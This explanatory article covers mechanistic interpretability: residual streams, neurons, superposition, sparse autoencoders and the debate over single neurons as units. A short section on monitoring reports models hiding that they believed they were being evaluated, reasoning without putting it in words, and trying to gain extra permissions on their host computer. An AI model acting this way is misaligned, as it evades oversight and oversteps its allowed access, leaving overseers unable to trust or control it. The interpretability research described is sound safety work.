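# Whether the features found in neural networks are real units, and how circuits produce them

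## Neurons, directions, features and circuits

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. People design the training process, but training sets the weights, the millions or billions of numbers a network runs on, and nobody writes down what those weights do. Researchers try to work it out afterwards. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into three steps: breaking the network into parts, describing what each part does, and checking whether the description is right.

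Much of the field's disagreement is about how to break the network into parts. A researcher might report that a language model has a feature for Paris, meaning that some pattern in the model's internal numbers stands for Paris and the model uses it when answering questions about France. Another researcher, using a different method on the same model, might find three patterns for Paris, or none. Does the network itself use any of these patterns as a unit, or are they products of the two methods? Understanding this question requires a rough idea of what happens inside a model. Most recent work concerns transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, though some of the oldest evidence comes from image networks.

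### How a transformer turns text into vectors

A transformer language model predicts what comes next in a text. It cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in a table called the token embedding. The vector has some hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer and an MLP layer. Finally, a matrix called the unembedding turns the last token's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's score, the higher the probability the model assigns to it as the next token.

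*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process in a way that much later work adopts. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream, computes something and adds the result back in. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers so far have written. Layers pass results to one another through the stream, which does no computing itself. What one layer writes stays there until a later layer cancels it.

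Attention layers move information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. From each token's stream, a head computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of one token's query with the key of that token and of each earlier one, multiplying the vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. It converts these scores into proportions that sum to one, mixes the values in those proportions, and multiplies the mixture by an output matrix. It then adds the result to the stream of the token the query came from. Elhage and colleagues point out that this process has two separable parts. The queries and keys determine where the head takes information from, and the values and output matrix determine what it takes and how it writes that information to the stream.

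Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers process each token's vector separately, and their hidden units are the model's neurons. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, define a neuron as one unit in the intermediate layer of the MLP, with a single number as its output. That number is the neuron's activation, though researchers also use "activation" for the whole list of such numbers at one layer.

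A neuron takes the dot product of the stream x with its input weights w and passes the result through a nonlinear function f, for instance one that turns every negative number into zero. The result is the neuron's activation, a = f(w · x). Many recent models also give each neuron a second set of input weights that acts as a gate. The neuron then adds a · v to the stream, where v is a fixed output vector (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). The text changes the size of a, and sometimes its sign, but v stays the same. Some neurons have an output vector that points almost opposite to their input weights, and Elhage and colleagues took this as a hint that such neurons delete information that earlier layers had put in the stream.

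### Reading a direction

A direction is a fixed vector in the space of possible activations, and an activation's dot product with it measures how strongly the direction is present. Suppose the residual stream held only two numbers, and the direction (0.6, 0.8) stood for "this text is about a city". If the stream is (3, 4), the dot product is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. If the stream is (4, −3), it is 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0. Both streams have the same length and neither has an entry near zero, but the first lies entirely along the city direction and the second is perpendicular to it.

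Suppose a layer now adds two units of (−0.8, 0.6), a direction at right angles to the city direction, to the stream (3, 4). The stream becomes (1.4, 5.2). Both numbers have changed, but the city reading is still 5, so researchers rarely try to interpret the separate entries of the residual stream. One could rotate the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and the model would behave exactly as before. Elhage and colleagues therefore say that the stream has no "privileged basis". Rotating the neurons' values, however, would change what the network computes, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron's number separately. This gives researchers more reason to study single neurons than single entries of the stream, although it does not show that each neuron stands for something.

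When two directions are not at right angles, adding to one changes the reading along the other. If the layer had added two units of (1, 0) instead, the city reading would have risen from 5 to 6.2 without any new information about cities. Two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles, and real networks have the same shortage on a larger scale. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that, halfway through a 50-layer model, the stream carries the outputs of a hundred times as many neurons as it has dimensions. One proposed solution is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly.

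The same arithmetic connects neurons in different layers. Take a neuron with input weights (0.6, 0.8) and output vector (0.5, 0). When the stream is (3, 4), the neuron's activation is 5, and it adds (2.5, 0) to the stream. A neuron in a later layer has input weights (0.4, −1). The virtual weight between the two neurons is the dot product of the earlier neuron's output vector with the later neuron's input weights, which is 0.2. Each unit of activation in the earlier neuron raises the later neuron's input by 0.2, so an activation of 5 raises it by 1. Real models also rescale the stream before each layer, which complicates the sum a little. A researcher can compute virtual weights from the model's weights without running the model on any text.

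The simplest way to find a direction is to record a network's activations on many texts about one thing and average them. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a network with three neurons whose activations on texts about cats average (0.8, 0, 0.35). If the activations on a new text point in nearly the same direction, that is some evidence that the network is processing something about cats. Researchers call this kind of detector a linear probe.

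### Circuits, and ways of interfering with them

A circuit is a set of units and the connections between them that carries out a computation. Elhage and colleagues found a well-known one in small attention-only transformers. Suppose a text contains "Harry Potter" and "Harry" then appears again. A head in an earlier layer has already written into the residual stream at "Potter" that the previous token was "Harry". A head in a later layer, which they named an induction head, uses that information to attend to "Potter" and raise its score as the next word. Such heads formed only in models with at least two attention layers, as expected of a two-step mechanism.

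To test whether a unit belongs to a circuit, researchers change it and watch the output. Ablation removes the unit's contribution, for example by setting its activation to zero. Patching replaces an activation on one input with its value from another. Sharkey and colleagues describe running a model on "the capital of France is" while inserting activations from "the capital of Italy is". If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, the patched activations carry whatever differs between the two prompts. The experiment doesn't test what the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer has to be a city. Steering adds a direction to the activations to push the model towards a behaviour, such as talking about cats.

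### Three meanings of "feature"

The word "feature" has at least three meanings in this literature, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

The word "feature" can mean a property of the input, such as a passage being in French or a picture containing a curve. The input has these properties whether or not any network responds to them. Having an odd number of letters is also a property of a paragraph, but a language model may not represent it at all.

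"Feature" can also mean something that the network represents and uses. This is the sense people care about when they ask whether a feature is real. It has no agreed formal definition, and Sharkey and colleagues list the lack of a satisfying one among the field's most significant open questions.

Finally, "feature" can mean any unit that a method produces. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active units out of a large dictionary. It produces thousands of units whatever activations it is trained on. A person or another model then labels each unit by looking at the texts on which it fires most strongly, and a unit labeled "God" enters the literature as a "God feature". Astral Codex Ten recounts that, on closer inspection, the supposed God feature might also fire on anything vaguely religious or awe-inspiring, or on text with no logical connection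 to God. Many researchers now prefer to call such units "latents", which leaves open what, if anything, they correspond to.

From here on, "feature" means something that the network represents and uses, and "latent" means a unit of a trained dictionary, whether or not it matches a feature.

### What would make a unit genuine

Without an agreed definition, people argue from tests. Five come up again and again.

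1. The network learned it. Training put the unit there, and the same search would not turn up something equally convincing in a network with random weights. This needs checking because, as Sharkey and colleagues note, strongly activating examples often suggest a plausible explanation even for a direction that someone picked arbitrarily.
2. Later layers use it. When a researcher ablates or patches the unit, the output changes in the way one would expect.
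3. Measuring again finds it again. A second dictionary, with another random start, another size or other training text, contains the same unit.
4. Its description predicts it. Someone who has only a short description can say, on fresh text, whether the unit will fire and how strongly.
5. The weights explain it. One can trace from the weights what makes the unit fire and what it does further on. In the most demanding version, researchers build a replacement by hand and the network still works, as one team did in 2020 with the curve detectors of an image network.

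A unit can pass some of these tests and fail others. A probe needs only a correlation to be a good detector, so it may pick up information that training put into the activations but that no later layer uses. A latent may not reappear when a dictionary is trained on different text. Sharkey and colleagues cite a comparison on a single model in which dictionaries trained on general web-style text mostly lacked a good latent for refusing harmful requests, while dictionaries trained on chat transcripts had one.

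Neurons pass the repetition test because the architecture fixes them. Anyone who opens the same model finds the same neurons, and that would be true even if the model had never been trained. Defenders of neurons therefore need a different argument. Tigges and colleagues named three ways, all concerning use or description, in which neurons could have failed as units: they might rarely play a role that anyone can identify, they might fire strongly on such a mixture of inputs that no short description covers them, or their descriptions might be too loose to predict when and how strongly they fire.

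A description of when a neuron activates can fail to reveal how it affects the model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports on a neuron in the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model towards the word "John", both when the subject is the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John.

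### Why monitoring depends on the answer

Developers have begun to rely on readings of a model's internal state to judge whether it is safe, partly because models' written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to what they compute. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the AI company Anthropic found its model Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, and that OpenAI has reported a similar loss of monitorability in GPT-6 Astra. Internal readings can reveal some of what the written reasoning omits. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a tool that translates activations into sentences. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool helped reveal cases in which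 the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so.

Anyone who relies on such a reading assumes that the unit behind it is what its label suggests. Astral Codex Ten describes a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview in which this assumption would have misled people. The model sometimes took overly aggressive actions, such as trying to gain extra permissions on the computer it was running on, and latents with labels like "security risk" and "unsafe code pattern" were active when it did. When Anthropic suppressed these latents, the model became more aggressive. They had apparently been part of the computation that held it back, along the lines of "this is a security risk, so I shouldn't do it". The latents affected behaviour, and their labels were not exactly false, but a safety team that suppressed them on the basis of the labels alone would have made things worse.

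Different uses also require different tests. A monitor that raises an alarm when a particular latent fires can rely on correlation alone, as long as the correlation also holds on texts unlike those its builders tested. Concluding that a model has no tendency to deceive because no latent for deception fired, however, would require the dictionary to contain every relevant feature, and the refusal example is a reason to doubt that it does.

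### Five views of what the units are

Researchers have given five main answers to the question of what a network's units are. Many who build sparse autoencoders hold that features are directions spread across many neurons, that they outnumber the neurons, and that a trained dictionary can separate them. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that "a network's own mechanisms are its legible building blocks", which in an MLP layer means the single neurons. Others look for the units in the weights, and propose splitting the weight matrices into parameter components that each implement one mechanism and together add up to the original weights. Some point to features such as the months of the year, which may lie along a curve or surface that no single direction captures. Others doubt that there is one right set of units, and would choose a decomposition to suit the purpose.

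One can hold different views about different parts of a model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among the MLP neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, grant that concepts need not line up with single neurons, but found that neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders. In a sparse basis, only a few units matter at a time. Shone and Dunlap observe that most of today's tools rely on learned dictionaries, directions in the residual stream or separate models that describe activations in words, and that few rely on neurons.

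## The case for features spread across many neurons

The idea that features are directions spread across many neurons came from a puzzle about single neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. It also mentions an older example, a neuron in the image network Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Such neurons are called polysemantic because each responds to several apparently unrelated things. Defenders of single neurons now dispute how common they are, but any that exist are hard to interpret. Someone who sees the language model's neuron fire can't tell whether the model has detected a citation or Korean.

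If the model treats citations and Korean text differently, the information that separates them is probably in the other neurons. Citations and Korean text might each activate this neuron along with a different dozen others. Each would then have its own pattern across the layer, and those patterns would distinguish them even though no single neuron did.

The linear representation hypothesis makes this idea precise. Each feature has a direction w, and the activation vector h is roughly a sum of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present:

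h ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Features can be complicated functions of the text, and only the last step, from features to activations, has to be a sum. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives two main reasons to believe that it is. In models that represent words as vectors, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen", as one would expect if gender and royalty were directions. And most of a network's arithmetic is linear, so a later neuron can detect a direction with a single dot product. The argument requires only that a large number of features be directions.

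The formula does not require each direction to match a single neuron, and it allows more directions than neurons if the network can tolerate some overlap. Spaces with many dimensions have room for a surprisingly large number of directions that are almost at right angles. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) shows mathematically that if only a few features are active at once, a network can represent a number of features that grows exponentially with its number of dimensions and still read them out linearly. The superposition hypothesis is the claim that trained networks use this room to represent more features than they have neurons.

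### Three features in two dimensions

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to work by hand. Three features share a two-dimensional space, and their directions point 120 degrees apart, like the blades of a wind turbine. Each direction has length 1, and the dot product of any two is −0.5. A dot product with each feature's direction gives a reading for that feature, and a ReLU then turns any negative reading into zero.

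| Active features, each at strength 1 | Readouts of features 1, 2 and 3 | After the ReLU | Correct values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |

With one feature active, the overlap produces two false readings of −0.5, and the ReLU removes both. With two active, each of those two reads 0.5 instead of 1. With all three active, the directions cancel, giving the same result as when no feature is active, so no readout could distinguish the two cases.

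Whether packing reduces the error therefore depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each of the three features is active with probability p, independently of the others. Exactly two are active with probability 3p²(1 − p), which gives a total squared error of 0.5, and all three are active with probability p³, which gives an error of 3. The average error is 1.5p² + 1.5p³. The network could instead give two features a dimension each and always guess the third's average value, for an average error of p(1 − p). If each feature is active on 1% of inputs, the error is about 0.00015 with packing and 0.0099 with the third feature ignored, about 65 times as large. The two errors are equal when p is one third, and above that ignoring a feature gives the lower error.

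The ReLU matters as much as the sparsity. Without it, the two false readings would remain every time a single feature was active, and the error they caused would outweigh the benefit of representing the extra feature. Elhage and colleagues note that a purely linear network never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions.

Language has many rare features, which are hardly ever active at the same time. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models know about people with only a modest public presence, including several of the paper's authors, who presumably come up much less than once in a million tokens.

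### What the toy models found

A calculation can show that packing would help a network, but not that training produces it. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues knew of no unambiguous demonstration of packing in a neural network, so they trained small networks on artificial data whose features they had chosen. Each input x was a list of feature strengths, most of them zero. The network multiplied x by a matrix W to compress it into fewer numbers, and was trained to reconstruct x from them as ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped and b is a bias. The columns of W are the feature directions, so the trained matrix shows which features the network kept and how it arranged them.

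In one experiment, the network had 20 features of decreasing importance and about five dimensions. When the features were active all the time, it gave each of the most important ones its own dimension and dropped the rest. As the features became sparser, it started to store extra ones at an angle to the others, beginning with the less important. At first it stored them in pairs, with two features pointing in opposite directions along one dimension. The change from dropping a feature to storing it this way was sudden, and the researchers compared it to a phase change.

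With 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, the feature directions formed regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues measured each feature's share of a dimension by dividing the squared length of its direction by the sum of its squared overlaps with every direction, including its own. For the three-feature example, this gives 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or two thirds. The trained features' shares clustered at two thirds, one half (opposite pairs), two fifths (pentagons) and a few other fractions.

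A further experiment tested whether a network can compute with packed features as well as store them. The task was to output the absolute value of each of 100 features using 40 neurons. Computing each absolute value separately takes two neurons, one for positive inputs and one for negative, so 40 neurons could handle only 20 features this way. When the inputs were sparse enough, the trained network handled more features than it had neurons. Many of its neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. Such a neuron would seem to respond to a single feature if someone checked only its strongest activations. Researchers had already noticed neurons in real language models that behaved this way.

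These experiments show that superposition can happen, and roughly when. They give little evidence about how much of it a language model contains. The team thought superposition would probably carry over to real networks, but was much less sure about the geometry. It wrote of its results in general that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

The best early evidence from real models concerned compound words. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for neurons that respond to phrases such as "social security" but not to other phrases containing just one of the two words. They found many in the early layers of the Pythia language models, and nearly all of them also fired for a huge variety of unrelated phrases. They then added together the activations of three neurons in one layer that responded to "social security". Each neuron had other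 triggers, some stronger than that phrase, but the sum separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed, because the three neurons had few other triggers in common.

This is what superposition among neurons should look like, but Gurnee and colleagues raise another possible explanation. Each of the three neurons might detect a simpler property, and "social security" might happen to combine these properties, as "living female soccer player" combines three. Gurnee and colleagues also found neurons in the middle layers that each seemed to detect only one thing, such as French text or code in the programming language Go.

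### The sparse autoencoder

If a layer holds more features than neurons, recovering them is a known mathematical problem called sparse dictionary learning. The goal is to find a large set of directions such that every activation vector is approximately a sum of only a few of them. A sparse autoencoder can do this with little compute. Researchers run the language model on a large amount of text, save the activation vectors from one layer, and train the autoencoder on them.

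The encoder turns an activation vector x into a longer list of latents f:

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

Each row of the matrix W_e reads one direction, and the bias b_e can hold weak readings at zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector:

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The columns of W_d are the dictionary. Each is a candidate for a feature's direction, and the matching latent measures how strongly that direction is present. Training adjusts both matrices to minimise a loss with two terms:

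‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. This is not enough on its own, because an autoencoder with more latents than inputs can rebuild the vector perfectly in countless ways, most of them meaningless. The second term, the L1 penalty, grows with the total activation of the latents and so favours explanations that use few of them. The researcher chooses λ, which sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity.

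Conjecture's interim research report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, tested whether a network trained this way would find the right directions. It used artificial activations built from known directions, with twice as many directions as dimensions. The decoder's columns came out close to the true directions, which slightly surprised the researchers. The method still worked with a dictionary several times too large, as long as the penalty was in the right range. The results on a small language model looked different enough from the artificial case that the team was not ready to say whether the method had found the model's features.

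A more powerful algorithm might pack and unpack directions better than a simple encoder with one matrix and one ReLU. Bricken and colleagues chose the simple encoder, which has about the same power as an MLP layer, partly because a stronger one might recover information that the language model itself could not use. The argument is sensible, though Shi and colleagues report that its proponents have not tested it.

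The L1 penalty has a side effect. Suppose an activation lies exactly along one dictionary direction, at strength 1. The loss is then (1 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ at 0.2, the latent settles at 0.9 although the true value is 1. Most later designs replace the penalty with something that limits how many latents fire without shrinking them:

- **TopK** keeps the k largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses the number directly. A later version, BatchTopK, fixes only the average over a batch, so that complicated tokens can use more latents than simple ones.
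- **JumpReLU** gives each latent a learned threshold. Below it the latent is zero, and above it the latent keeps its full value.
- **Matryoshka** builds on BatchTopK and deals with a different problem. A specific latent can take over some of a general latent's cases, so that, say, a latent for words starting with S stays silent on one particular S-word. Training therefore requires the first part of the dictionary to rebuild the activations alone, then a larger part that includes it, and so on, which keeps the early latents general.

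Shi and colleagues collect the results. On one open model, the Matryoshka design cut a measure of this kind of takeover from 0.49 to 0.05, but it also lowered explained variance by two percentage points. A team that used TopK to train 16 million latents on GPT-4 kept the share of latents that never fired to 7%, compared with up to 90% without countermeasures. But better reconstruction doesn't guarantee more understandable latents. Raters who compared an earlier redesign, the gated SAE, with the original found them about equally interpretable, although the gated version often needed only half as many active latents for the same accuracy.

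### The latent for Arabic script

Bricken and colleagues gave the method its most thorough early demonstration. They chose a transformer with a single layer and 512 neurons, the simplest kind of language model they felt they did not understand, and trained sparse autoencoders on eight billion of its activation vectors. They mostly analyzed a dictionary of 4,096 latents. One of these seemed to respond to text in Arabic script, which Persian and Urdu also use, and they ran five tests on it.

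The first was specificity, meaning whether the text is in Arabic script when the latent fires. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. That second share rose with the strength of the activation, from 25% when the latent was barely active to 98% at activations above 5.

They then tested sensitivity, or whether the latent fires whenever Arabic script appears. Over 40 million tokens, its activation had a correlation of 0.74 with a score for how Arabic the text was. The latent missed some Arabic script. For example, it didn't fire on the prefix "al-", but another latent specific to Arabic script fired in exactly those places.

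The researchers also tested the latent's effect on the output. When they removed its contribution, the model got worse at predicting Arabic-script tokens, and the only tokens it predicted better were punctuation marks that other scripts share. When they gave the model a list of the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the latent at its highest observed value, the text that followed matched the latent's label. This effect on the output is probably the most persuasive of the five results, because the autoencoder was trained only on the activations, with no information about what the model did with them. A latent that merely summarised patterns in the text would not be expected to affect the output so neatly.

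The team also checked whether the Arabic-script latent merely duplicated a single neuron. Among the 20 strongest examples for every neuron in the layer, Arabic script appeared only once. The latent's direction had sizeable weights on 27 neurons, and the three largest weights were negative. The neuron whose activity best matched the latent's responded to a mixture of non-English languages. It makes sense for languages to share a neuron, since a passage is rarely in two languages at once. Anyone studying this model one neuron at a time would have missed the Arabic-script latent.

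Finally, they trained a second transformer on the same data from a different random start and fitted a separate dictionary to it. The activity of one latent in this dictionary had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the first model's latent. The match could partly reflect the shared training data. The team ran a separate check on a network with scrambled weights.

Latents for DNA sequences, Hebrew and base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits) gave similar results, though the team acknowledged that it picked all four because they were easy to test. To see whether they were typical, one team member scored a sample of 162 latents and neurons without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that he could not guess what it stood for. The median latent scored 12, on a scale where anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable. Given written explanations of the units,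 a language model correctly picked out the tokens they promote 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%.

The dictionary did not capture everything the layer does. Replacing the layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions kept 79% of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions. A dictionary of 131,072 latents kept 94.5%.

### Dictionaries for production models

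Many people doubted that the method would scale from a one-layer model to a useful one. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model. They trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the rebuilt vectors explained at least 65% of the variance in the originals.

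The latents were more abstract than those of the small model. The best known responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, including in images, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. Others responded to sarcasm, deception and errors in code. Raising a latent's value pushed the model's output towards whatever that latent responded to. However, about 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with 2% in the smallest.

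The team had also moved from the MLP neurons to the residual stream halfway through the model. Nobody expects single entries of the residual stream to mean anything, so finding more interpretable directions there is weaker evidence against neurons as the units than the Arabic-script result was. Someone could accept everything that Templeton and colleagues found and still hold, as Linsefors does, that there is little superposition among MLP neurons.

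By 2025 enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders had cooled. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) describe two large comparisons in which sparse autoencoders lost to simpler methods. One covered 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used the latents did not beat classifiers that used the model's raw activations in any of the settings tested. In the other comparison, asking a model to mention a concept worked better than turning up the matching latent. After these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority.

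Peng and colleagues argue that both comparisons tested the wrong use of dictionaries, because the researcher already knew which concept to look for. A rebuilt vector contains less information than the original, so a method aimed directly at a known concept has an advantage. Dictionaries are more useful when the researcher doesn't know what to look for, because they supply a list of candidates. One study used them to find which properties of a headline predict how many people engage with it.

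Anthropic's safety researchers use dictionaries in much the same way. According to the company's *Circuits Updates* (2026), they usually start with a transcript in which a model behaves worryingly, look for the latents that were active, and use those latents to monitor other transcripts or trace how the behaviour arose. This is slow because even a short transcript can produce thousands of latent activations, and many latents track uninteresting matters like syntax.

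One remedy is to average the residual stream over a turn of conversation before training the autoencoder. In a test, a model answered 95 when asked for the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The most active ordinary latents concerned digits and arithmetic, while the most active turn-averaged latent concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model judge chose the turn-averaged latents as the better description of the turn 77% of the time, but the ordinary latents were better for telling turns apart.

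This is a respectable record of usefulness, but the original claim was more about the model's own units. A dictionary could be an excellent source of hypotheses even if its features weren't those units.

### Superposition and polysemantic neurons

Calling a neuron polysemantic describes what it responds to. Superposition is one explanation of why it responds that way, though people often treat the two as the same thing.

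A network can have polysemantic neurons without superposition. Shi and colleagues start with two features, each on its own neuron, and rotate both feature directions by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features. But the directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere with each other, and reversing the rotation would give each feature its own neuron again. Random starting weights can have a similar effect. Several features may come to share a neuron early in training and continue to share it, even when the network has enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

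Bricken and colleagues found that polysemantic neurons can lower a model's loss even without superposition, which ended their hopes of building models with clean neurons from the start. In a simple example, a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and the text has four equally common features, A, B, C and D. Only one feature is present at a time, and each calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model can predict the next token with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise has to split its probability among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. The team had trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition,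 and the neurons still had no clean interpretation.

The inference is safer in the other direction. If a layer's neurons respond to far more features than there are neurons, some of them must respond to more than one. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) makes the related point that a model that linearly represents more concepts than it has dimensions has to put them in superposition. Showing that a layer holds more separately readable features than it has dimensions would therefore settle the question, but this is hard to do in the language models where it would matter most. Gurnee and colleagues' three neurons do not show this, since nobody counted the features in that layer.

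The size of a dictionary does not show how many features there are either, because the researcher chooses it. Gemma Scope is a public collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, and its makers warned that 30 million latents would not establish 30 million features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says that dictionary learning can find interpretable features even without superposition, and still calls superposition in large language models a hypothesis. The Arabic-script latent is good evidence that a useful unit need not be a neuron, but much weaker evidence that the layer held more features than neurons.

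### What the view's defenders concede

Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are really made of features or features are just a convenient description, though they thought the matches between two models favoured the view that features are real. They also suspected that there was some polysemanticity in their latents' weaker activations. A latent whose direction differs slightly from the true feature's will fire weakly for the wrong things. Templeton and colleagues say that their set of latents is incomplete and that they have no rigorous way to tell whether it reflects the model's computations.

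An autoencoder also looks for single straight directions in one layer at a time, so it can break up a feature that lies along a curve or develops over several layers. Latents can split or differ between training runs, and every dictionary leaves some reconstruction error.

Shi and colleagues distinguish six claims that a result might establish about a feature: (1) the activations contain some information about it; (2) a decoder of a stated kind can read its value accurately; (3) a method has found the direction the network itself uses; (4) replacing the activations with reconstructions preserves the model's behaviour; (5) changing the feature changes behaviour in the expected way; and (6) the account of the feature predicts the results of new experiments. There is good evidence for claims 1 and 5 about the Arabic-script latent. Nobody has shown that its direction is the one the network uses,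 because the true directions are known only for artificial data. Nor has anyone measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from superposition rather than the other causes.

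## The case for single neurons as the units

In 2026 several groups argued that superposition explains few of the mixed responses that had made neurons look unreadable. If they are right, researchers can study a network's neurons directly, without training a second network to untangle them. The groups argue that people misread the early evidence, and they also present new measurements on recent language models, most of which have a more complicated kind of neuron than the models in the early papers.

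### Gated neurons

A traditional neuron takes one dot product with the residual stream, and a gated neuron takes two. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, write out what such a neuron adds to the stream x:

Swish(g · x) × (u · x) × v

Here g holds the gate weights, u holds a second set of input weights, and v is the neuron's fixed output vector. The function Swish(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)) is similar to the ReLU but smooth. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero, but it dips below zero in between, to a minimum of about −0.28. The neuron's activation is the product of the first two terms, so its sign depends on both.

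| Gate (g · x) | Input (u · x) | Swish(gate) | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.76 | 5.28 |
| 2 | −3 | 1.76 | −5.28 |
| −2 | −3 | −0.24 | 0.72 |
| −2 | 3 | −0.24 | −0.72 |

When the gate is open (positive), the activation can be large and either positive or negative. A positive activation adds the neuron's output vector v to the stream and a negative one subtracts it, so one neuron can have two different effects. Researchers call the two signs the neuron's poles. Shone and Dunlap report that the gate of the "John" neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is open only when the activation is negative, so the neuron promotes "John" by subtracting its output vector.

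Tools built for older kinds of neurons can miss what a gated neuron does. Gerstner and Schütze examined a neuron in the last layer of the open model OLMo-7B whose output vector closely matches the direction for the word "again". On 67.7% of tokens, its gate was positive and its input negative, so it pushed the model away from "again". The strongest of these cases usually came just before an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "later". On another 17%, the gate and input were both negative, which gives a small positive activation. The strongest of those cases came where "again" was a plausible next word, for instance after "once". The other two combinations showed no clear pattern, even though the neuron's largest positive activations came from one of them, when the gate and input were both positive. Someone who looked only at those largest activations would have seen "door" followed by "volcanoes"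 and missed the neuron's connection to "again".

### An old circuit, read again

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, now rejects evidence that he helped to produce. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a circuit in the image network Inception v1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons in the next layer. They and their colleagues presented it in *Zoom In* (2020), which introduced the idea of superposition in circuits. They thought the network was storing the car feature across the dog neurons, and that later neurons would recover it from the combination.

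Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, which matters because storing something is only useful if the network can retrieve it. He attributes the connections to ordinary generalization and knows of no other published circuit with the right shape. According to the news site Newsroom America, in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he also now thinks that the famous neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars is responding to a V shape they share.

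Superposition's best-known example no longer supports it, so there is less reason to think that trained networks pack features into their neurons this way. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues still show that superposition can happen, and the mathematics behind it still holds.

Cammarata's retraining experiments are stronger evidence, because they test the proposed cause. According to the superposition hypothesis, neurons mix unrelated things because the network has too few neurons for its features. The last layer of Inception v1 looked like a good example, since almost none of its neurons were readable. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but added architectural improvements that other researchers had devised to help deep layers learn. Afterward, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret, so a shortage of neurons can't have made the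 original ones unreadable.

He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for all cars where a larger one had separate neurons for many kinds of car. If networks responded to a shortage of neurons by packing unrelated features into each one, the smaller networks should have had more neurons with unrelated triggers, and they did not.

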